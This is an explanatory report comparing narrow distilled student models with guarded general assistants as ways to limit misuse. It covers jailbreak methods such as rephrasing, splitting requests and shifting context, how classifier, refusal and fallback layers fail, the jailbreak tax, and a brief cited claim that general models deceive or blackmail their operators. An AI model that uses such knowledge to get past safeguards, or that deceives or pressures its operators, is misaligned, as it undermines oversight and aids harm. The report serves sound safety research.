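# Deploying narrow student models instead of general assistants to limit misuse

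## What narrow students and guarded general assistants are

A company that has trained a capable general AI model must decide how to let other people use it. Most companies release it as an assistant that answers questions on almost any subject, after training it to refuse dangerous ones. A less common proposal is to keep the general model private and release only small models trained from it, each good at one job. The choice matters because some users want to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and one kind of release may help them more than the other. The two also differ in how useful they are to everyone else.

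### One developer, two releases

Suppose a developer has a model that can translate a hospital's discharge letters, repair a payroll program and explain how to grow a virus. The last task is dual-use, meaning that a correct answer can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A vaccine researcher and someone planning to infect people might ask for it in the same words.

How much the developer should worry depends on uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of causing harm above what other available sources allow. A model gives almost no uplift by repeating a textbook found in every library, but it may give a good deal by working out why a particular lab culture keeps dying. Because uplift is relative to other sources, it can shrink without the developer doing anything, for instance if a rival releases an equally able model with no safeguards.

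The developer's first option is a guarded general assistant, which is the whole model offered to the public with two kinds of protection. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests it could answer, typically by training it on examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warned that such safeguards might soon become "load bearing", because models were approaching the point where releasing them without safeguards would be unsafe.

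A jailbreak is an input that gets an answer past these safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, common methods include rephrasing the harmful request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and embedding it in a different context. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all harmful requests in a field, so a person who finds one doesn't need a new one for each question. Researchers can measure how well current safeguards resist jailbreaks, and the results vary a lot with the attacker's skill and patience.

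The other option is to release narrow students. The developer uses the general model as a teacher and trains a smaller student model on the teacher's outputs for one bounded task or a small family of tasks. For the hospital, the developer would collect letters, have the teacher translate them, review the dataset, train a small model on it, test that model and hand it over. The payroll firm would get a different student. Neither customer would send requests to the teacher.

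Small models can do surprisingly well on narrow tasks. *TinyStories* (2023) noted that models with around 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English, even after extensive training. The project then trained very small models on simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to find out how small a model could be and still write coherently. But a model that only writes stories is no use to the payroll firm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a developer has to build and maintain many specialised models to cover what one general model does.

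### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Distillation trains the student to bring its probabilities close to the teacher's, by minimising a measure of the gap between them called a divergence. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $P$ for the teacher's probabilities and $Q$ for the student's, it is

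$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary.

Take a vocabulary of just three words and a discharge letter that has reached "Take the tablets with". The teacher gives "food" a probability of 0.70, "water" 0.20 and "milk" 0.10. The untrained student gives them 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.50} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.25} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 0.236 - 0.045 - 0.092 = 0.099$$

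Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce this divergence. If the student's probabilities change to 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, the divergence falls to about 0.001. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly. In practice, the training program averages the divergence over every position in many texts.

The student learns from all three probabilities, including those of the words the teacher ranked below "food", because wrong answers also carry information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the paper that gave the method its name, illustrates this with an image classifier. The classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the teacher generalises. To give such small probabilities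 more influence on the student's training, the network's raw scores are divided by a "temperature" before being turned into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A developer can also skip the probabilities and train the student on text the teacher has written, as the TinyStories project did.

This objective is important for misuse because it averages over only the inputs that the developer supplies. If no discharge letter touches on growing viruses, training doesn't push the student to copy what the teacher knows about it. Training doesn't push the student away from that knowledge either, and one of the 2015 experiments shows why this matters.

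Hinton and his co-authors distilled a teacher network that recognised handwritten digits into a student, but left every image of a 3 out of the student's training data. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its errors came from a badly set bias that made it answer "3" too rarely. Once they raised that bias, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They also trained a student only on 7s and 8s. After a similar correction, it misread only 13.2% of the test images, even though most of them showed digits it had never seen. It had presumably learned about those digits from the teacher's probabilities, which reflected how much each 7 looked like a 1 or a 9.

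Digits favour this sort of leakage because there are only ten of them, they share strokes, and the student already had an output for each. A student trained on discharge letters seems much less likely to pick up a laboratory protocol. Still, the result shows that a student can learn more than its training examples contain.

### Three places to stop misuse

A developer can try to stop misuse by limiting what the model can do (capability), what goes in and out of it (interface), or who may call it (access). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinctions. The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it lacks the dangerous ability. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs explicit mitigations, including limits on who can use that ability and for what purposes.

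Refusal training belongs with interface controls rather than limits on capability, even though it changes the model's parameters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training alters surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities intact, and further training on only dozens of harmful examples can undo it. Engineers call a capability that remains in the model but is blocked by training "suppressed" rather than "removed", and experiments can distinguish the two by trying to restore the capability.

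The guarded general assistant relies mainly on its interface, where refusals and a classifier are meant to limit misuse. Its capability is broad because customers pay for that, and access is loose because the product is for the public. So when a jailbreak gets past the refusals and the classifier, little else keeps the user from the teacher's full knowledge unless the developer notices and closes the account.

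A narrow student limits misuse by lacking hazardous knowledge. A model that only takes in a letter and returns a translation also has a smaller jailbreak surface, which is the range of inputs and outputs through which a misuser can try to get harmful help. If the hazardous knowledge is truly absent, the interface matters much less, and the developer could in principle give customers the model's files to run themselves. If the student's own task is hazardous, however, the developer has to restrict access instead. The developer can use structured access, which is a controlled interface with rules on who may use the model and for what, or a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

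A developer can combine the two approaches, for example by putting a classifier in front of a student or filtering dangerous material out of a general assistant's training data. The two options differ in which protection must still work when the others fail.

### Where the idea comes from

The case for narrow systems predates chat assistants, but for most of its history it did not concern misuse. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. He proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task, which together could do everything a general intelligence might do. One of these services would develop new services. He gave language translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe.

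Drexler gave a chapter to the risks that remain in this picture, including three sentences on people who would misuse AI services. He wrote that these services are neutral in their applications and that people can already use them to do harm. Better services, he added, could further empower bad actors but could also help to detect them and defend against them. He called for study of new policy options in response.

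The boundedness Drexler wanted differs from the kind that stops misuse. He argued that a system can keep to a narrow task while knowing a great deal about the world, and that such knowledge may even improve a translator. That is a reasonable response to the fear that the translator will develop goals of its own, but it doesn't address jailbreaks. A translator that has learned from virology textbooks in order to translate them well is bounded in Drexler's sense, yet it still holds knowledge that an attacker might want to extract. His services are also general when taken together, so a person who could call all of them would lack few capabilities.

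The industry then moved towards general models. OpenAI presented GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and within a few years single models were translating, summarising and writing code. Later calls for specialisation were reactions to that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, asked the industry for "narrow, specialized A.I. tools" in an October 2025 essay in The New York Times, and quoted the core of it on his own site in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*. Much of his complaint was about errors and poor returns on investment. The safety passage, which also circulated under the heading *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* (2025), contrasts general models that deceive or try to blackmail their operators with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving systems. Marcus argued that these narrow systems will not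 misbehave in that way because their operating parameters are so much narrower. Like Drexler, he was worried there about what the system does of its own accord. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that an intelligence need not be general to be extremely useful. That bears on how much usefulness people give up by using a narrow student, but not on how safe the student is.

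In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), the safety researcher Stephen Casper proposed limiting what models know rather than which tasks they perform. He wrote that models in high-stakes settings should know only what their application requires. He added that he was not covertly arguing for very narrow AI, since many applications need broad abilities.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI, contains the closest proposal to the release choice described here, which it calls "cyber-tool provision". It suggests that a developer whose general model poses both biological and cyber risks could give defenders a model that handles only software engineering and cybersecurity. An attacker who obtained this model could still use it for cyberattacks, but not for biological harm. The report lists four ways to narrow the model: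 distillation, unlearning (disrupting the model's internal handling of unwanted subjects), refusal training and filters. It notes that jailbreaks defeat refusals and filters, which may make distillation and unlearning more attractive. It also notes that nobody had yet shown that these methods can limit a model enough while keeping it good at its intended tasks. The Frontier Model Forum likewise classes distillation as exploratory, and reports that developers rely more on protections they apply after deployment.

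### The claim and the two doubts

The argument for narrow students rests on the claim that a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge a model lacks. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering hazardous biology out of a model's training data. As EleutherAI's summary of the paper illustrates, a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses to talk about bombs.

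Stated this way, the claim is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is in establishing that the student lacks the capability. A developer can test this by having skilled attackers jailbreak the student and train it further, then checking whether they get closer to a harmful result than they would with the other sources open to them. This is an elicitation test, a deliberate attempt to bring out a capability that a model seems not to have. If the attackers gain nothing, they have found no uplift from the student. The developer should then run the same test on the guarded general assistant, because a student that gives a little uplift may still be safer to release than the assistant.

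There are two main reasons to doubt that narrow students will limit misuse well. First, some narrow tasks are themselves hazardous. A student that only finds exploitable flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the software's owner, and *ReAD* (2026), which presents a method for distilling chosen capabilities on a small training budget, acknowledges that cheaper distillation may also make dual-use specialists cheaper to produce. Second, a "narrow" model may have abilities it doesn't display, as did the student that had never seen a 3.

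## Measuring how well a guarded general assistant resists misuse

Before comparing a narrow student with a guarded general assistant, the developer needs to know how much the assistant helps misusers. This is hard to measure because a current assistant is a model with several other systems around it, and an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a public assistant how to grow a virus. An input classifier checks the request before the model responds. If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse because it was trained to refuse such requests. If the model does answer, an output classifier checks the answer and can block a hazardous reply to a question that looked innocent. Clifford reviewed these methods in *Preventing AI Misuse*, when GPT-4 was a leading model, and judged none of them wholly reliable.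 Developers combine them in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail against another.

The layers don't always run in that order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a general assistant released in September, describes a two-stage check on cyber requests. A probe, a detector that examines the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the second model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

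When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, called a fallback. The developer also logs traffic and later searches it for patterns that no single request would reveal. Clifford notes that a user who repeatedly triggers the filters may get a warning, reduced access or a ban. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

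### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is an unusually well-documented example of this design. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted users can access. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, in which outsiders collect Fable's answers to train competing models. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

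In biology and chemistry, the launch version rerouted most requests, whatever their purpose. For cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguished more finely between uses. The classifiers should block ransomware, sabotage of power grids and other uses that help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block penetration testing and exploit writing, although security professionals do both every day. Requests to scan public systems often go through, and requests to debug code or install patches nearly always should.

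Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". When the margin is wide, the classifiers allow only requests that look clearly safe. An attacker whose disguise is slightly imperfect therefore still fails, and one who barely succeeds tends to get something of little value.

Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, because the classifiers fired consistently and the fallback model, Opus 4.8, handled the tasks. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift relative to Opus 4.8. That comparison is sensible if Opus 4.8 is already on sale, but a misuser still gets Opus 4.8's help without a jailbreak, except where Opus 4.8 itself refuses. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful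 attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the weaker fallback model.

A developer comparing this assistant with a narrow student therefore needs to measure both the help the fallback gives to anyone who asks and the help the stronger model gives to someone who gets past the classifiers. Two models from the same company can differ widely. In an Anthropic test that asked for working exploits of known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. The help available from the fallback also increases whenever the developer upgrades it. By August, for example, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

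Anthropic has kept this design through two upgrades. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again presents one underlying model under two names, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version, Fable. These safeguards suppress Fable's hazardous capability, so its resistance to misuse depends on how well they hold.

### What failed attacks can establish

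Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. Outside testing organisations also found none for long tasks that the model carries out alone, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one during a brief initial testing period. Fable 5 complied with none of another outside partner's single-message harmful cyber requests, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

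How reassuring is a thousand hours without a success? Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of finding none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

With $T = 1{,}000$, this chance falls below 5% once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.003. So the result is good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes these testers more than about 330 hours on average, or eight weeks of full-time work, but weak evidence for any higher figure. That much work would deter most lone amateurs, but probably not a criminal group that expects to make money from it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports a total of thousands of hours across all testers, which raises the bound in proportion.

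The calculation counts all hours equally, even though attackers differ in skill. The institute's progress in a short window suggests that a very skilled team may achieve more in a few days than everyone else does in months. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely, and only aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Such a defence depends as much on how quickly the developer notices a jailbreak as on how long an attacker takes to find it.

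Counting jailbreaks is also a poor measure, because many of them give an attacker nothing new. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 and several rival models could find the same flaws, which suggests the bypass gave almost no uplift. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

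The episode led Anthropic to draft a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero whatever its other properties. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale has five levels, the highest of which is "critical", so Anthropic's report of no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 does not rule out one rated "high".

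### What one layer can hide

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates why a developer should test each layer separately. Before OpenAI released the model on 17 November, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, received several versions built on the same model but with different safeguards. One test measured how often each version refused to help someone evade DNA synthesis screening, the checks that companies run on orders for custom-made DNA to avoid supplying dangerous sequences.

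An early version refused 2.1% of the requests with its biological classifiers switched off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused all of them, because the classifiers blocked the requests regardless of the model's own behaviour. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers.

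Anyone who had tested only the finished product would have seen a perfect score before and after the repair. The difference appears only when a classifier misses something. If $m$ is the chance that the classifiers miss a harmful request, and $a$ is the chance that the model then answers it, the chance that the user gets help is

$$P(\text{help}) = m \times a$$

The early version's second layer stopped almost nothing on this task. With $a$ at 0.979, about 98 in 10,000 harmful requests would get an answer if the classifiers missed one in a hundred. If the model refused nine times in ten on its own, the number would be 10.

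This calculation overstates protection against real attacks. SecureBio measured refusals on requests that reached the model normally, but a jailbreak that fools a classifier may also make the model more willing to answer, so both safeguards can fail together. A refusal rate can also understate protection. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this reduces the direct risk, but warned that the same help could transfer to a harmful sequence.

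The model behind these safeguards had substantial capabilities. A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the screening test. The early version without classifiers scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Weaker refusal behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. As classifiers improve, developers may feel less pressure to keep refusal training strong, and they won't be able to detect the decline from the finished product's test scores.

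### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Attackers who get past every layer may still receive worse answers than an ordinary user would. A complicated jailbreak gives the model extra work to do, and it makes more mistakes. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If a model answers a share $A$ of test questions correctly in normal use and a share $B$ under a jailbreak, the relative loss is

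$$\text{tax} = \frac{A - B}{A}$$

If jailbreaking a model greatly reduced its capability, that loss, called the jailbreak tax, would itself be a useful safeguard. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real products. The study used five multiple-choice benchmarks of scientific and biological knowledge as a stand-in for harmful ability. It tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

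The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. A loss of that size would take a model that normally gets 60 questions in 100 right down to about 40. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort, which would take a model that normally gets 90 right down to about 83. Better models handle the extra work more easily, so the loss shrinks as models improve.

The average also obscures large differences between the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues tested them with 25 harmful requests against the biology classifier protecting the study's three guarded models. Most jailbreaks rarely got through, but the best one did 92–100% of the time, depending on the model, while reducing performance by less than 5%. That attack should matter much more to a developer than the other 27, since a capable attacker will choose the one that works.

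The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models, all of them older than Fable 5, so the evasion rates are weak evidence about Fable's newer classifiers. The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning, at 21.8% on the most demanding benchmark compared with 12.0% on the one that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary experiment where the model had to carry out a task rather than answer a question, the average loss was 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6. Making a weapon is more like a long task than a quiz, so the loss may still provide some safety there. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right given the trend.

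A developer choosing between the two releases should therefore assume that a successful jailbreak of a strong assistant gives the attacker nearly all of the model's ability. If narrow students lack the hazardous capability, their advantage in this worst case grows as teachers improve.

### What the safeguards cost harmless users

Nearly all blocking affects people who mean no harm. Suppose the classifiers reroute 5% of a million sessions, and 100 of the million come from misusers. Even if the classifiers catch all 100, the other 49,900 rerouted sessions come from harmless users. Nobody knows the true number of misusers, but the proportions would be similar for any plausible guess.

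The safeguards affected biology more than any other subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms and lab results. It still reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers can't yet use it for their work.

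In September, Anthropic told programmers in *Made with Fable 5.1* to expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A developer can always reduce false blocking by permitting more, even if its safeguards are no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

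These percentages also lack a baseline. An 85% cut could take false blocking from 4% of harmless biology questions to 0.6%, or from 40% to 6%. False blocking and refusal of harmful requests also need to be measured together, because an assistant that refuses everything will stop every misuser. SecureBio's refusal test measures both. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that OpenAI model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

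Safeguards can also make a model worse at work unrelated to the hazardous field. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. paddo observed that the lost points came from tasks with no cybersecurity in them. The drop is about 8% of Mythos 5.1's score, slightly more than the average drop jailbreaks caused in Opus 4.6. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but it's uncomfortable that safeguards can weaken a model for honest programmers about as much as jailbreaks weaken it for attackers.

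Some customers respond by leaving. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, the guarded assistant's good record is weaker evidence about overall misuse.

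### Whether the help brings anyone closer to harm

Uplift trials test whether people get further with a model than without it, which refusal rates and test scores don't show. Researchers randomly assign people to work with a model or with ordinary sources only, then compare how many in each group succeed.

Hong and colleagues ran such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about novices than any written test, because people can know the right procedure and still ruin a cell culture. But a trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. If the groups were equal in size and a tenth of the people without a model succeeded, the trial would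 probably miss a doubling of that rate. The models were also more than a year behind those on sale in December 2026.

Developers' own assessments of newer models are less reassuring. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This doesn't directly contradict the trial, because Anthropic based its judgement on expert attacks, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI specialists. Either the models have improved enough to matter, or these methods overstate what novices can do in a laboratory. Repeating the novice trial with a current model would do much to settle the question.

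Exercises with the newest models have used skilled participants instead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from Anthropic's test of Mythos 5.2, which gave participants 16 hours on one of two scenarios. In the scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the scenario about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

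The time savings are large, but they are based on participants' opinions and graders' estimates rather than a comparison with a group that tried without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

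The exercise also leaves out the safeguards, which limits its use for a release decision. A developer would learn more from a trial with three groups: one using ordinary sources, one using the guarded assistant and free to try jailbreaks, and one using the unguarded model. The difference between the first two groups is the uplift from the guarded assistant, and a narrow student model would have to provide less uplift than that to be an improvement.

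### Figures to collect before comparing

A developer should have these figures for each hazardous field, and should use the same tests on the student wherever they apply:

- The uplift that the unguarded model gives over ordinary sources, for novices and for skilled people.
- The uplift that the fallback model gives without any jailbreak.
- The share of harmful requests that get through with all layers running, and again with each layer switched off in turn.
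- The skilled hours that testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, or spent without finding one, along with who the testers were.
- The ability left after the best jailbreak, measured on long tasks as well as on questions.
- The time from a jailbreak's first use to its detection, and from detection to repair.
- The share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, counted per request and separately for professionals in the field.
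- The drop in performance on ordinary work when the safeguards are on.
- The date and exact configuration of every test, since a change of classifier, fallback or rival product can make last season's figures useless.

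## Choosing tasks for students, including dual-use tasks

Once the developer has figures for the guarded assistant, it can decide which tasks to give to students. Some tasks are poor candidates from the start, because narrowing a student doesn't make a dangerous task safe to offer to everyone.

### Writing the task down

For each task, the developer should first specify which inputs the student accepts, which outputs it may return and who may use it. An invoice reader, for example, accepts a scanned invoice, returns a fixed set of fields such as supplier, date and total, and is open to anyone. "Help with laboratory work" is too broad because it limits neither inputs nor outputs, so a student trained for it would be a small general assistant.

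The developer then asks whether a perfectly correct answer to any permitted input could itself advance serious harm. Assuming perfect answers is reasonable even for a small model, because the developer will be trying to make it accurate and later versions will probably get closer. Keeping the student on task cannot remove this risk, because the student would give the harmful answer by doing its task correctly.

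The answer puts the task in one of three groups:

- Some tasks are harmless when done correctly. No permitted input has a correct answer that gives real help with serious harm, so the developer can offer the student to the public once tests show that it has no other dangerous abilities.
- Others are close to hazardous work. Most correct answers are harmless, but a few permitted inputs have harmful ones, or the student needs knowledge that a misuser could also use. The developer should tighten the specification until those inputs fall outside it, and should test the student harder.
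- A task is hazardous in itself if an ordinary correct answer is just what a misuser wants. The developer has to restrict who can use such a student, or not build it.

"Real help" means uplift, so a task can change groups as public tools improve.

In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a similar review for models trained on biological data, before anyone builds them. Developers would need a review if they can reasonably expect their model to have a capability of concern, such as predicting changes that make a virus more transmissible, or if they plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would weigh risks against benefits and recommend proportionate safeguards. Hanke and colleagues think this is feasible because many biological models have a single purpose that their developers know from the outset. EVEScape, for example, predicts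 viral mutations that escape the immune system, and that purpose alone would trigger a review.

This scheme works less well for a student trained from a general teacher, because the student may also pick up abilities nobody intended, like the digit classifier that learned to recognize 3s without seeing one in training. Sorting the task covers only the intended ability. So it's worth asking the same question about the training data, including the teacher's outputs as well as the customer's files.

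Anthropic already sorts cyber requests in roughly this way, using classifiers on Fable 5 with four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. In the high-risk category, legitimate and harmful requests differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authority. Under the three-way sorting, prohibited and high-risk uses would both count as hazardous in themselves, and low-risk dual use would count as close to hazardous work. A classifier judges one request at a time, but a developer choosing a student's task has to judge every request the specification permits, and one hazardous part can change the verdict on the whole task.

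In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concentrates on tools for design, engineering, optimisation and experimental planning, and mostly sets aside those for benign classification, interpretation and quality control. This division is a reasonable first guess about which tasks are hazardous, but even a model that returns a single number can be hazardous if a misuser can use the number to choose between designs.

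### Six tasks sorted

| Task | Permitted inputs and outputs | Permitted users | Could a correct answer advance serious harm? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice extraction | An invoice in; supplier, date and amounts out | Anyone | No | Harmless when done correctly |
| Translation | A document of a stated type in; the same document in another language out | Anyone | Hardly, because the user already has the content | Harmless when done correctly |
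| Code completion | Unfinished code in; the next few lines out | Programmers | Occasionally, if the code is malware | Close to hazardous work |
| Finding software flaws | Source code in; a list of flaws out | The code's owners | Yes | Hazardous in itself |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | A failed routine procedure in; a likely cause and remedy out | Laboratory staff | Yes, for some organisms and methods | Close to hazardous work, and hazardous in itself if it covers virology |
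| Predicting how a mutation affects a viral shell | A changed shell sequence in; the chance that the shell still forms out | Gene-therapy laboratories | Yes | Hazardous in itself |

Invoice extraction is the easy case because a correct answer can reveal only what the invoice already contains, and a fixed set of fields leaves little room for anything else.

A translator has a much larger output than the invoice reader, but the user supplies the content. Someone could use it to read a foreign paper about a pathogen, but free translation tools already do that, so the uplift is close to zero. The developer can reduce the uplift further by accepting only one type of document, such as discharge letters. The translator may still pick up knowledge from its training texts, so the developer should test it more than the invoice reader.

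Code completion is a harder case because the student is given only a fragment of the program. A few lines that encrypt every file in a folder could belong to a backup program or to ransomware. A completion provides little help, since somebody still has to design the rest of the program, and the developer can keep it that way by limiting the length of completions. If the specification expands to writing whole programs from descriptions, the developer should classify the task again.

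Troubleshooting advice for protocols mostly helps honest researchers with ordinary problems, such as a spoiled reagent, but similar advice can rescue an experiment with a dangerous organism. A capable teacher model would also have a lot of knowledge to pass on to a student. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on its fixed-question tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. Written advice may still not be enough in a real laboratory, as the novice trial suggested.

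The developer also cannot rely on the stated purpose of a request, because beneficial work can require handling dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists also isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A developer can still offer a student that troubleshoots experiments from a closed list of routine methods and harmless organisms, but a student whose list includes virology should be classed as hazardous.

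For hazardous tasks, the users named in the specification matter as much as the inputs, but naming "gene-therapy laboratories" as the users keeps others out only if the developer can check who is using the model. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In its assessment, the company linked significant dual-use research to state actors of concern who routinely get around its access controls.

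### Finding software flaws

A student model that finds security flaws in code helps intruders as well as the code's owners. Specifying that only owners may use it would not by itself prevent this, because the student cannot determine who owns the code it receives. Anyone can download open-source code, for example, and submit it.

There is still a good argument for letting many people look for flaws. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and disclose them responsibly. One repair protects everyone who installs it. So Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Fable 5 aim to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and from writing exploits automatically. Finding flaws that existing tools already catch counts as low-risk. The same rule could apply to students, and a student's group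 would then depend on how good it is at finding flaws. A student that only repeats what ordinary scanners report would be close to hazardous work at most, while one that finds flaws they miss would be hazardous in itself.

The argument about disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw reports it. A publicly released student model would also find flaws for people who keep them secret, and even reported flaws need someone to fix them. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* reports that one month into Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, developers had issued 97 patches for 1,094 confirmed serious flaws, leaving about 1,000 open. Anthropic called the gap between finding and fixing flaws a major challenge. An attacker with the same list could exploit the flaws before they are patched.

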